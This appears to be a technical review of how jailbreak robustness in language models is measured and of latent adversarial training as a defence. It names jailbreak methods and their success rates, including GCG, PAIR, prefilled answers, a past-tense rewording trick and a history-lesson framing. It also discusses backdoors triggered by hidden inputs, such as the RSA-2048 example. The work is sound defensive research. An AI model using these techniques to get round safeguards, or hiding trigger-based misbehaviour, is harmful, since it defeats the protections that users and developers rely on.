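Judges can also miss harmful answers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of harmful answers a judge missed could rise by up to 24 percentage points after changes such as a different style of answer. Safety training can alter a model's style, so a lower attack success rate after training may partly reflect harmful answers that the judge no longer recognises. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not cover adversarially trained models, so its error rates can't be assumed to apply to them.

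Judges' errors also don't necessarily cancel out when researchers compare models. Beyer and colleagues applied the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges to 5.3 million answers from 25 models. StrongREJECT gave consistently lower attack success rates, but the gap varied enough between models and attacks to change some rankings. They also reanalysed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automatic judge rated about 87.5% of o1's answers safe and 78.9% of Claude's, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004). Human raters put the figures at 92% and 90%, which is no clear difference (p ≈ 0.38).

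Beyer and colleagues recommend using more than one judge and checking a sample of, for example, 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. Schwinn and colleagues propose doing without a judge in some studies. A researcher could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular input, then measure how often an attack extracts the key. Success would be unambiguous, and the researcher would know in advance that a successful attack exists. They acknowledge that a defence could do well on such a task and still fail against real requests. People who worked directly with harmful requests found that rewording them in the past tense defeats many models. Key-extraction tests seem well suited to comparing attack algorithms, but they can't replace tests of whether a model is safe to use.

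### Average success and best-of-all

Most evaluations run several attacks. Two common ways to combine the results are to average the attacks' success rates and to report the best-of-all success rate, which is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. Suppose evaluators test ten requests with three attacks. The first attack succeeds on request 1, the second on request 2, and the third on requests 3, 4, 5 and 6. Their success rates are 10%, 10% and 40%, an average of 20%. The best-of-all success rate is 60%, because at least one attack succeeds on six of the ten requests.

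The gap between the average and best-of-all depends on how often the attacks break the same requests. If the first two attacks had instead broken requests 3 and 4, the average would still be 20%, but best-of-all would be 40%. Best-of-all is usually closer to the real threat because it assumes an attacker who can try all three methods and needs only one to work, whereas the average assumes one who picks a method at random. Best-of-all also reveals a serious weakness to one attack that good results against the others would obscure in the average. In Hu and colleagues' tests of the model trained with latent perturbations, the average over five attacks was 24%, while best-of-all was 94%.

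Even so, best-of-all is only a lower limit on vulnerability. Adding a fourth attack might raise the rate by breaking request 7, but it can't lower the rate, because request 1 would still count as broken. A best-of-all rate of 60% shows that the model is robust on *at most* 40% of the requests, so the measure is an upper bound on robustness, not a lower bound as Hu and colleagues describe it. Schwinn and colleagues point out more generally that attacks can bound a model's worst-case behaviour from only one side. A bound from the other side needs a mathematical proof that no permitted attack works, which is very difficult because language models are large and text is complex.

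The limit also assumes that the judge labels answers correctly. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, a completely safe model would have a best-of-all rate of about 14% across five attacks, assuming one answer per attack and independent errors. Adding attacks can raise the rate but never lower it, so two best-of-all rates are comparable only if they cover the same attacks.

### Measuring side effects

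A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so evaluators also test whether a defence has made the model less useful. The common benchmarks for this measure quite different things.

MMLU, the multiple-choice test, can show whether a model has lost knowledge but not whether it has begun refusing ordinary requests, because evaluators usually just compare the probabilities of the answer letters. MT-Bench uses open-ended questions, and another language model grades the answers. The full version includes a follow-up to each question, but Sheshadri and colleagues used a single-turn version, which doesn't test whether a model can sustain a conversation.

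XSTest measures over-refusal directly, using 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to stab a balloon to pop it. OR-Bench is larger and also uses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but Beyer and colleagues consider some of them ambiguous. One asks for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. Refusing it might be overcautious, or it might be what the developer wanted. Hu and colleagues report the share of XSTest prompts that a model answers, while Chen and colleagues report the share of OR-Bench prompts that it refuses, so a higher score is better in the first case and worse in the second.

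These tests need to be held out too. Hu and colleagues note that the developers of circuit breaking included XSTest in their training data, so that defence's high XSTest score is weak evidence of how it treats unfamiliar harmless requests. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and tested on others, so their test prompts were new but of the same kind. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones. A model that complies with almost all of these may still do poorly on XSTest, whose harmless prompts are meant to mislead a model into refusing.

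Comparing two defences at a single setting can be misleading, because developers can usually make a model more robust by having it refuse more requests. Suppose defence A allows 10% of attacks to succeed and answers 60% of harmless borderline requests, while defence B allows 20% and answers 90%. A may be the better method, or its developer may have chosen a more cautious setting. To find out, evaluators need to adjust the settings until both defences answer the same share of harmless borderline requests, then compare attack success rates.

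Hu and colleagues do this for some of their comparisons. They vary the number of attack steps during training and the penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour on harmless text, then plot robustness against XSTest compliance. At equal compliance, a model trained on the generated prompts that were best at eliciting harmful answers was robust to 78% of inpainting attacks, compared with 39% for a model trained on the least effective prompts. If compliance had not been matched, part of such a gap could have come from one model refusing more requests of all kinds.

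### Chance, seeds and attack budgets

Many harmful-request datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and researchers often use only some of them. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Two defences with measured attack success rates of 45% and 55% may therefore be equally robust.

Training also introduces chance through the random seed, which controls choices such as the order of the training examples. A different seed can produce a model with different weaknesses. Sheshadri and colleagues used three seeds, which give only a rough idea of this variation, and their standard errors do not include the uncertainty from the choice of test requests.

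The attacker's budget can matter more than either. PAIR may query the target model up to 60 times per request, while the best-of-N attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 attempts. Some evaluations count a success on any attempt, whereas others count only the answer to the final prompt. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate and comparing the other. A defence that holds for 50 attempts and fails by the 500th may be useful because the attack needs more attempts, but a paper that tested only 50 would have reported it as unbroken.

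The same attack with the same nominal budget can give different results. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable variations in prompt format, filtering of invalid tokens and numerical precision, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system prompt, a standard set of opening instructions, lowered the rate to 47%. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, failing to account for one invisible whitespace token lowered the success rate from 91% to 63%. A researcher who made that mistake while testing a new defence could easily credit the defence with the drop.

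### What a held-out result must state

Before anyone can call a result held-out robustness, the researchers must state:

- which requests, topics and attack families they used for training and for choosing the settings, and which of these are new in the test;
- whether the test attacks aim for the same kind of harmful answer as the training did, and whether anyone adapted an attack to the defence;
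- which judge and threshold they used, and how often people agreed with its verdicts on the defended model's answers;
- the success rate of each attack and the best-of-all rate, with the number of attempts and the computation allowed;
- how often the model answers harmless requests that were absent from training, with rival defences compared at equal compliance;
- how many test requests and training seeds they used, and how much uncertainty each adds.

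## Why perturb activations instead of prompts

Developers can train and test a model only on attacks that someone has already invented, but attackers will keep inventing new ones after its release. Latent adversarial training tries to get around this by changing the model's hidden (latent) activations, instead of the prompt, to find failures. Researchers hope that a model that behaves well under these changes will also behave well on prompts nobody has thought of.

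### Where the idea came from

The technique began in image recognition. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2017) perturbed the hidden layers of image classifiers, mainly to make them more accurate on ordinary pictures. Training already computes gradients at every layer, so they saved the signs of the gradients from one batch of images, scaled them, and added them to the activations of the next batch. This took almost no extra computation. When they perturbed every layer of a network trained without this method, its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 21.7%. Perturbing only the input in the same way had almost no effect.

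They then trained networks on CIFAR10 and attacked the input images with a single gradient step, $r=\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, which changes every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

| What the adversary perturbed in training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Under attack, $\epsilon=0.02$ | Under attack, $\epsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% | 67.5% | 34.7% |
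| The input | 88.7% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| Hidden layers | 91.2% | 88.0% | 68.4% |

The network trained with perturbations to its hidden layers saw no altered images during training, yet it resisted the attacks far better than the undefended network. It was also the most accurate on ordinary images. Against the stronger attack, though, training on perturbed inputs worked better. Developers who know which attack to expect may do best to train on it directly, so the case for perturbing hidden layers depends on attacks they don't expect.

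Researchers worried about AI systems that fail rarely but catastrophically had discussed such attacks separately. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) builds on a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Ordinary adversarial training has to find the inputs that make a model behave unacceptably, but some of them may be impossible to construct during training. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody knew in 2019. A model could behave well except when its input contains those factors. Testers would have to factor the number to trigger the failure, but the model would only have to multiply two numbers to recognise the factors.

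Christiano therefore proposed relaxing the adversary's task by letting it describe an input instead of producing one, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input and gives Christiano's two conditions for a useful kind of pseudo-input. It must still be easy enough for the model to never misbehave on any pseudo-input of that kind, and if the model does misbehave on one, the adversary must be able to find it easily.

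Latent adversarial training also relaxes the adversary's task, but it lets the adversary change the model's activations rather than describe a situation with a pseudo-input. If some internal signal indicates that the factors are present, the adversary might be able to switch it on without factoring anything. Casper and colleagues, who tested the method on unfamiliar attacks in 2024, credit the idea to posts by Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn published between 2019 and 2022.

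### The argument and its weak points

The argument for perturbing activations has four steps:

1. The space of prompts is too large to search.
2. A model's activations represent the concepts it uses more compactly than prompts do.
3. An altered activation can therefore trigger a failure that is hard to trigger with a prompt.
4. Training against the altered activation also protects the model against the unknown prompt.

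It is hard to dispute that there are too many prompts to search. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the point that when catastrophic inputs are extremely rare, finding even one can take a prohibitive amount of computation. Nor does a clean test record offer much comfort. Hubinger considers a model that passes $n$ tests and then receives $m$ requests of the same kind. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the tests, the chance of at least one failure among the requests is

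$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

After a model passes a million tests, the chance of at least one failure is 50% over the next million requests and 99% over the next hundred million. Even these estimates assume that the requests resemble the tests, and attackers try to find requests that don't.

However, the size of the prompt space is also a reason to perturb token embeddings, where gradients work just as well. The case for perturbing deeper layers depends on how the model represents concepts. Casper and colleagues argue that representations become more compressed, abstract and structured as information passes through the layers. The idea behind "compressed" is that one direction in activation space may stand for a concept that thousands of different prompts could express. There are no fewer numbers to search, because a transformer's residual stream has as many numbers per token as the embedding. They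 cite several studies in which researchers changed a language model's high-level behaviour by altering its activations. These studies show that the model represents some concepts in a convenient form, but not that it represents everything relevant to harmful behaviour that way.

Whether a change to the activations can trigger the failure depends on how large the change may be. Without a bound, an adversary can reproduce the effect of any jailbreak of the same length as the original prompt, including one that nobody has discovered. Let $f(x)$ be the activations that a plain request $x$ produces at some layer, and let $x'$ be a jailbreak of the same length that makes the model comply. If the adversary adds $f(x')-f(x)$ to the activations at every position, the layers above receive the same input as they would from the jailbreak, so the model gives the next token the same probabilities.

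But an adversary without a bound can force almost any output. At the final layer, it could push the activations toward whichever word the model is supposed to avoid, and no amount of training could make a model withstand that. A bound $\epsilon$ makes it possible for the model to resist, but $f(x')-f(x)$ may be larger than $\epsilon$, in which case the adversary can't reproduce that jailbreak. Christiano's two conditions therefore conflict, because a smaller bound makes it easier for the model to behave well under every permitted perturbation but harder for the adversary to find a failure.

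The final step, from the altered activation to the unknown prompt, is the weakest. Many of the activations the adversary can create would never come from a real prompt, so training may prepare the model for states it will never be in. Casper and colleagues accept that the adversary isn't limited to realistic activations, but they see this as an advantage because it lets the method make up for the gap between the failures developers have identified and those they haven't.

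Their reply works only if training makes the loss small even for the worst perturbation within the bound. The loss would then be small for every other perturbation within the bound, including those that match real jailbreaks, and the impossible activations would not weaken the guarantee. In practice, the gradient search may miss the worst perturbation, and the loss may remain large. The model could then have improved mostly against activations that never occur, and may have lost some ordinary performance in the process. The looseness explains how protection *could* extend to unknown prompts, but whether it does has to be tested.

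### The adversary's search

Casper and colleagues divide the model at the layer they want to perturb. The layers up to that point compute $f_{\theta_1}$, and the rest compute $g_{\theta_2}$. With $\theta=(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, untargeted latent adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

This is the standard adversarial training formula with the perturbation $\delta_i$ applied to the activations instead of the input. The norm $\|\delta_i\|_p$ measures the perturbation's size, which is the ordinary length of the vector for $p=2$ and the largest absolute value among its entries for $p=\infty$. The adversary is untargeted because it raises the loss on the right answer $y_i$ without aiming for any particular wrong answer.

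Casper and colleagues solve the inner problem with projected gradient descent, the procedure that Mądry and colleagues used on images. Despite the name, the adversary climbs the loss. A typical version, with a step size $\eta$, goes as follows:

1. Run the lower layers on the input and record the activations $\ell=f_{\theta_1}(x)$. Set $\delta$ to zero or to small random values.
2. Run the upper layers on $\ell+\delta$. Keeping the parameters fixed, compute the loss and its gradient with respect to $\delta$.
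3. Take a small step that increases the loss, for example $\delta\leftarrow\delta+\eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)$.
4. If $\delta$ now exceeds the bound, replace it with the nearest permitted perturbation. For $p=2$ this means shrinking the vector to length $\epsilon$; for $p=\infty$ it means cutting off every entry at $-\epsilon$ or $\epsilon$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Then keep $\delta$ fixed and update the model's parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed activations.

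The fourth step is the projection. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range between the smallest and largest unperturbed activations in the batch. This reduces the risk that the search moves into a part of activation space unrelated to the task.

The adversary perturbs activations only during training. Casper and colleagues use these perturbations as a stand-in for unforeseen inputs the finished model will meet. They are not trying to stop an attacker who can edit activations, since someone with that much access could just fine-tune the model.

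### A model with one number

A toy model illustrates the possible benefits and drawbacks of this training. It has one activation $h$, which equals 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The model computes a refusal score, or logit, $z=wh+b$, and refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Suppose that $w=2$ and $b=0$. The model refuses the harmful request 88% of the time and the harmless one 12% of the time. The adversary may now move $h$ by up to 1.5. The right answer to the harmful request is a refusal, and since $w$ is positive, lowering $h$ makes a refusal less likely. With steps of 0.5, the search proceeds like this:

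| Step | Perturbation $\delta$ | Activation $h+\delta$ | Logit $z$ | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 27% |

A fourth step would take $\delta$ to −2, and the projection would return it to −1.5. The probability that the model refuses the harmful request has fallen from 88% to 27%.

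Training can now adjust $w$ and $b$. The attack changes the logit by $1.5w$, so one defence is to make $w$ smaller and $b$ larger. With $w=0.5$ and $b=2$, the logit under attack is $0.5\times(-0.5)+2=1.75$, and the model still refuses 85% of the time. But this robustness comes mostly from making refusal depend less on what the user asked. The logit for the harmless request is now 1.5, so the model refuses that request 82% of the time instead of 12%.

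This outcome is avoidable. With $w=8$ and $b=6$, the model refuses the harmful request 88% of the time under attack and the harmless one only 12% of the time. The attacked request has an activation of −0.5 and the harmless one has −1, and a large $w$ magnifies that difference. Training favors these values only if the data include harmless requests.

Even the better solution can make the model refuse harmless requests. Suppose a harmless request sounds dangerous and has an activation of −0.5 without any attack. The attacked harmful request has the same activation, so the model refuses both 88% of the time. If no real request of either kind had an activation near −0.5, refusing there would affect no harmless requests and prevent no harmful responses. If the bound were 2, the adversary could give the harmful request exactly the same activation as the original harmless one, and the model would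 have to treat the two alike, whatever $w$ and $b$ were.

### Results on unfamiliar attacks

Casper and colleagues tested the method on image classification, text classification and text generation. For each task, they compared it with adversarial training at the input, which for text meant perturbing the token embeddings. As a control, they also added random perturbations of the same size as the adversary's to the same hidden layer. If the control did equally well, the benefit would come from noise and not from the adversary.

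All three methods can trade ordinary performance for robustness, so Casper and colleagues trained models with each method under several bounds and evaluated each run at several points. They then found the Pareto frontier, the models that no other model beats on both ordinary performance and robustness. The area under this frontier summarises how good a method's trade-off is.

The image experiment gave the clearest result. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs and perturbed the activations just after the network's last block of convolutional layers. They tested the models on 18 attacks from an existing benchmark, leaving out two others that were too similar to the attacks used in training. Latent adversarial training improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than input-level adversarial training did, and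 it produced every model on the frontier. Random perturbations produced none, so the direction of the perturbation evidently mattered.

The 68% compares two improvements and is not a 68-percentage-point gain in the classifier's accuracy. It may be high partly because input-level training worked poorly. In most of the input-level runs, most of the models became *less* robust to the unfamiliar attacks than they were before the training.

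For text classification, they fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa-v3-large to recognise passages in which someone gets injured. People had written the test attacks by hand to fool such classifiers, and none of the methods trained on altered text. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that the classifier scores a random injury passage higher than a random passage without an injury. Here the gain in area under the Pareto frontier from latent perturbations was only 1.1% greater than from embedding perturbations. Latent perturbations did best for models that balanced ordinary and robust performance, but not along the whole frontier.

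This small difference matters more for language models than the large one on images. Both methods used gradients to search a continuous space, so the comparison isolates fairly well the supposed advantage of deeper representations, which was slight on this task.

The text generation experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and involved no attacks. Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, then on 10,000 desirable ones while applying each method. They did this with two datasets: Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, and BeaverTails, which labels answers as harmless or harmful. Afterwards they measured the loss on new examples of both kinds. A good result was a low loss on desirable text and a high loss on undesirable text, since a high loss means the model is unlikely to write that text.

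On Anthropic's data, no method was clearly better than the others. Models that assigned lower probability to the preferred answers also assigned lower probability to the rejected ones, probably because the two sets are so similar. On BeaverTails, latent perturbations consistently offered a better trade-off than embedding perturbations. But a high loss on a harmful answer shows only that the model is unlikely to write that answer in response to the given prompt, and an attacker would change the prompt. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no jailbreaks, so these results don't show whether the method makes a chatbot harder to jailbreak. They also tested whether the method removes trojans, which are hidden behaviours they had planted in the models, and got mixed results on text generation.

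The choice of layer complicates the comparison. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and selected those with high ordinary and robust performance. For the injury classifier, they report how different layers performed on the same handwritten attacks. If they used these results to choose the layer, the attacks were absent from training but not fully held out. This selection could explain some of the 1.1% advantage, particularly since the embedding method had no layer to choose.

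The best layers for text were also surprisingly early, at layer 3 of 24 in the classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama. If only the abstractness of the representations mattered, later layers should have worked better. Early perturbations may work better because they leave more layers above them that can learn to correct the damage, but Casper and colleagues did not test this.

Casper and colleagues describe latent adversarial training as less predictable and harder to configure than input-level adversarial training. Results are sensitive to the layer perturbed, and the bound on the perturbation's size is difficult to interpret or to choose on principle. Pixels all have similar ranges, but some neurons' activations vary far more than others', so a change of the same size can be trivial for a neuron that varies widely and drastic for one that varies little. They tried scaling the perturbation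 by how much each neuron normally varies, but this made no clear difference.

An untargeted adversary is also limited when the right answer is a refusal. It can raise the loss by making the model write nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. For future work, Casper and colleagues suggested giving the adversary specific harmful text to elicit and training the model never to produce it.

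## Training against a targeted harmful answer

In 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues acted on a suggestion from Casper and colleagues and gave the adversary a specific harmful answer to aim for. They called the method targeted latent adversarial training and applied it to jailbreaks, backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase switches on) and knowledge that a model was supposed to forget.

### Two answers with opposite roles

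Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a safe answer $c$ and a harmful answer $r$. The adversary and the model both use both answers, in opposite directions. Written token by token, with $\delta$ for the perturbation, their losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\delta)=-\sum_t\ln p_\theta(r_t\mid x,r_{<t};\delta)-\sum_t\ln\big(1-p_\theta(c_t\mid x,c_{<t};\delta)\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}(\theta)=-\sum_t\ln p_\theta(c_t\mid x,c_{<t};\delta)-\sum_t\ln\big(1-p_\theta(r_t\mid x,r_{<t};\delta)\big).$$

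The adversary changes the perturbation $\delta$ to lower the attack loss, and training changes the parameters $\theta$ to lower the defence loss. The defence loss is the toward-and-away loss of ordinary refusal training, computed with $\delta$ applied. The attack loss is the same expression with the two answers swapped.

In the standard formula for adversarial training, the adversary only raises the model's own loss. Here, such an adversary would begin by suppressing the refusal, with almost no pull toward harmful text, even though the defence loss contains the harmful answer. If $p$ is the probability of a harmful token, raising $-\ln(1-p)$ pushes up the token's score with a strength of only $p$, which is tiny in a model that already refuses. Lowering $-\ln p$, as the attack loss does, pushes with a strength of $1-p$. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the two strengths are 0.001 and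 0.999.

Without the safe answer to train toward, the model would learn only which text to avoid under attack, and it could lower the away loss by producing gibberish or a different harmful answer.

### One training step

Suppose that a model opens its reply to some request with the first word of the refusal 90% of the time and with the first word of the harmful answer 2% of the time. Counting only these two tokens, the attack loss is 6.21 and the defence loss is 0.13. A training step then goes as follows:

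1. Run the model on the request and add a perturbation to the residual stream at the positions of the prompt's tokens, leaving the answer's positions alone.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and adjust the perturbation by projected gradient descent to lower the attack loss, shrinking it whenever it exceeds its bound. Suppose the refusal's first word falls to 10% and the harmful answer's rises to 85%. The attack loss is now 0.27.
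3. Freeze the perturbation and compute the defence loss, which has risen to 4.20.
4. Compute a further loss on harmless conversations, with no perturbation. Update the parameters to lower the sum of the two losses.
5. Discard the perturbation and start again with the next batch.

The third step shows why the adversary helps. The model already refuses the plain request, so the defence loss is close to zero and the model has little left to learn from that request. The perturbation raises the loss more than thirtyfold, and the toward loss pushes up the refusal's first word with a strength of 0.9 instead of 0.1.

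Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt because the model and the adversary train on different answers. In these models, the activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones, so the prompt's activations are the same whichever answer follows. One perturbation can therefore be used in all four terms of the two losses. Perturbing only the prompt also makes the adversary more like most real attackers, who control the prompt but not the answer.

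For the jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues placed adversaries at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of their two 32-layer models. The procedure optimises the four perturbations together, but each has its own bound, $\|\delta^{(l)}\|_2\le\epsilon$. The total change at layer 30 can exceed $\epsilon$ because the layers in between transform the earlier perturbations and carry them forward. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four roughly evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb. They chose $\epsilon$ by trying different values.

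The loss on harmless conversations is the one from their refusal training. For Llama 3, the divergence penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big[p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the parameters before training.

The same scheme works with other losses. To remove backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues used a preference loss, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The adversary minimised the same loss with the two answers swapped. For unlearning, the adversary raised the probability of the text that the model should forget.

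Like Casper and colleagues, they found the method hard to configure. Results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation. Training needed safeguards against numerical errors, and it was unstable when they combined latent perturbations with R2D2's optimised suffixes. In an experiment on forgetting the Harry Potter books, they tried to fix the awkward bound by rescaling activation space so that the adversary could move further in directions where activations naturally vary more. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. They switched to LoRA at the same time, so the rescaling may not have been the cause.

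### Does the target matter?

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with an untargeted adversary, which was optimized only to stop the model from refusing. The resulting model was about as robust as the one trained with a targeted adversary, or slightly less so, against most attacks, but it was much less robust against prefilled answers and GCG. Untargeted training harmed general performance less than targeted training did, but more than refusal training without perturbations.

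The two exceptions, prefilling and GCG, both rely on a compliant opening, and the harmful answers in the training data tend to begin with one too. This may explain the exceptions. If so, part of the targeted adversary's advantage may not extend to attacks that aim for a different opening.

### Perturbing the embeddings: CAT and CAPO

The targeted approach does not require perturbing hidden layers. Xhonneux and colleagues developed a version at about the same time that perturbs the token embeddings. Their main method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), first looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most probable,

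$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\ \text{for every token } i}\ \ln p_\theta(r\mid E(x)+\delta),$$

where $E(x)$ is the sequence of the prompt's embeddings. Leaving out the weights on each term, it then minimises

$$-\ln p_\theta(c\mid E(x)+\delta^*)+\ln p_\theta(r\mid E(x)+\delta^*)-\ln p_\theta(y\mid u),$$

where $u$ is a harmless prompt from UltraChat and $y$ its answer. The safe answer $c$ is the same short apology for every request. Seven harmless examples accompany each harmful one.

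CAT's adversary tries to make the harmful answer more likely but does not separately make the refusal less likely. CAT's away loss is $\ln p$ with a floor. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried the better-behaved $\ln(1-p)$ form but found no model that was both robust and useful, although Sheshadri and colleagues used that form successfully. It may have failed for Xhonneux and colleagues because they applied it to the probability of the whole answer, which would leave the loss with almost no effect.

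The second method, CAPO, replaces these terms with a preference loss. It compares the attacked model with the original model on the plain request:

$$h=\ln\frac{p_\theta(c\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)}-\ln\frac{p_\theta(r\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta^*}(r\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the value used for Gemma, the loss is smallest at $h=2$. The target is for the attacked model's odds of giving the safe answer over the harmful one to be $e^2\approx7.4$ times the original model's odds without an attack. If the original odds were 1,000 to 1, the target is about 7,400 to 1. The loss rises again beyond the target, which limits how far the model drifts. CAPO trains on no harmless data.

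Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. AutoDAN, one of the attacks they used, evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 70.0% → 5.0% | 12.5% → 5.0% | 27.5% → 15.0% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 70.0% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5.0% | 27.5% → 12.5% |
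| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 25.0% → 5.0% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40.0% → 40.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 25.0% → 0.0% | 12.5% → 0.0% | 40.0% → 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65.0% → 0.0% | 90.0% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 75.0% → 5.0% | 60.0% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 42.5% → 5.0% | 10.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

The training contained no text attacks, yet GCG's success rate fell sharply in every row, so robustness to perturbed embeddings evidently can carry over to real prompts. It carried over less reliably to PAIR, which still succeeded on most requests to Mistral.

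To test whether the adversary was responsible, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with CAPO's preference loss but no perturbation. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-Mini, a change of one request each. This shows that CAPO depends on its adversary, but not that fine-tuning without one is useless. Without a perturbation, the model only has to improve odds that already favour refusal by a factor of 7.4 to reach the loss's target. An attack can reduce those odds by a far larger factor, and the model then has to make up the whole reduction. Sheshadri and colleagues' refusal training doesn't stop at a fixed improvement, and it cut GCG's success rate by four-fifths on Llama 3 without any perturbations.

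A crude search for the perturbation apparently works. Training with perturbations found in one large gradient step lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for the usual ten small steps. The difference is four requests, so it does not show that one step is better.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between how well Gemma models resisted embedding attacks and how well they resisted GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated this correlation from only four models. When they removed the bound on the perturbation, the embedding attack broke every model they tested. This is reassuring in one respect. Some defences look robust only because they make gradients useless to an attacker, but here the gradients still led to successful attacks.

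A perturbation at layer 30 leaves the model fewer layers to correct the damage than one at the embeddings, but it has few ways to affect a long answer, because only the attention blocks above it can carry the change from the prompt to the answer's positions. An adversary at the embeddings can reach only the deeper states that the lower layers compute from input vectors, whereas one at layer 16 can add a direction to the residual stream that no input within the bound, or perhaps no input at all, would produce.

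### Jailbreak results on two Llama models

In their main experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their full method perturbs the embeddings and the four hidden layers during refusal training. They used the same six attacks, three seeds and StrongREJECT judge as for refusal training alone. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the results were:

| Attack | Original model | Full method (± standard error) |
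|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 3.3% ± 1.0 |
| Prefilled answer | 48.8% | 6.8% ± 2.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7% | 0.9% ± 0.2 |
| Many-shot combined with GCG | 16.5% | 0.0% ± 0.0 |

Adding the perturbations to refusal training cut the success rate of prefilled answers from 13.5% to 6.8% and that of GCG from 3.9% to 0.9%. It also reversed the rise in PAIR's success rate.

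Sheshadri and colleagues report that their full method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure on Llama 2. They also found the finished Llama 3 model relatively difficult to jailbreak by hand, though they succeeded with a harmful question presented as part of a school history lesson.

### What the latent perturbations add

The Llama 3 models were trained either without perturbations or with perturbations to both the embeddings and the hidden layers. The results therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from the hidden layers, and the embedding perturbations could account for most of it.

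On Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a version with embedding perturbations alone. Its success rates show how much room for improvement was left for the latent perturbations:

| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Original, StrongREJECT judge | Embedding perturbations, StrongREJECT judge | Original, HarmBench judge | Embedding perturbations, HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
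| PAIR | 17.7% | 3.0% | 39.0% | 17.7% |
| Prefilled answer | 27.7% | 4.3% | 59.4% | 14.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 0.7% | 22.9% | 2.1% |
| GCG | 16.8% | 1.9% | 41.7% | 8.0% |
| Many-shot combined with GCG | 20.8% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 0.0% |

Perturbing the hidden layers could lower the success rate of any attack by at most 4.3 percentage points, as scored by the StrongREJECT judge. The standard errors were 2.1 points for prefilling and 1.2 points for PAIR, the two attacks whose success rates had the most room to fall. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the full method was the most robust on average, but three training runs are too few to establish the size of such a small advantage.

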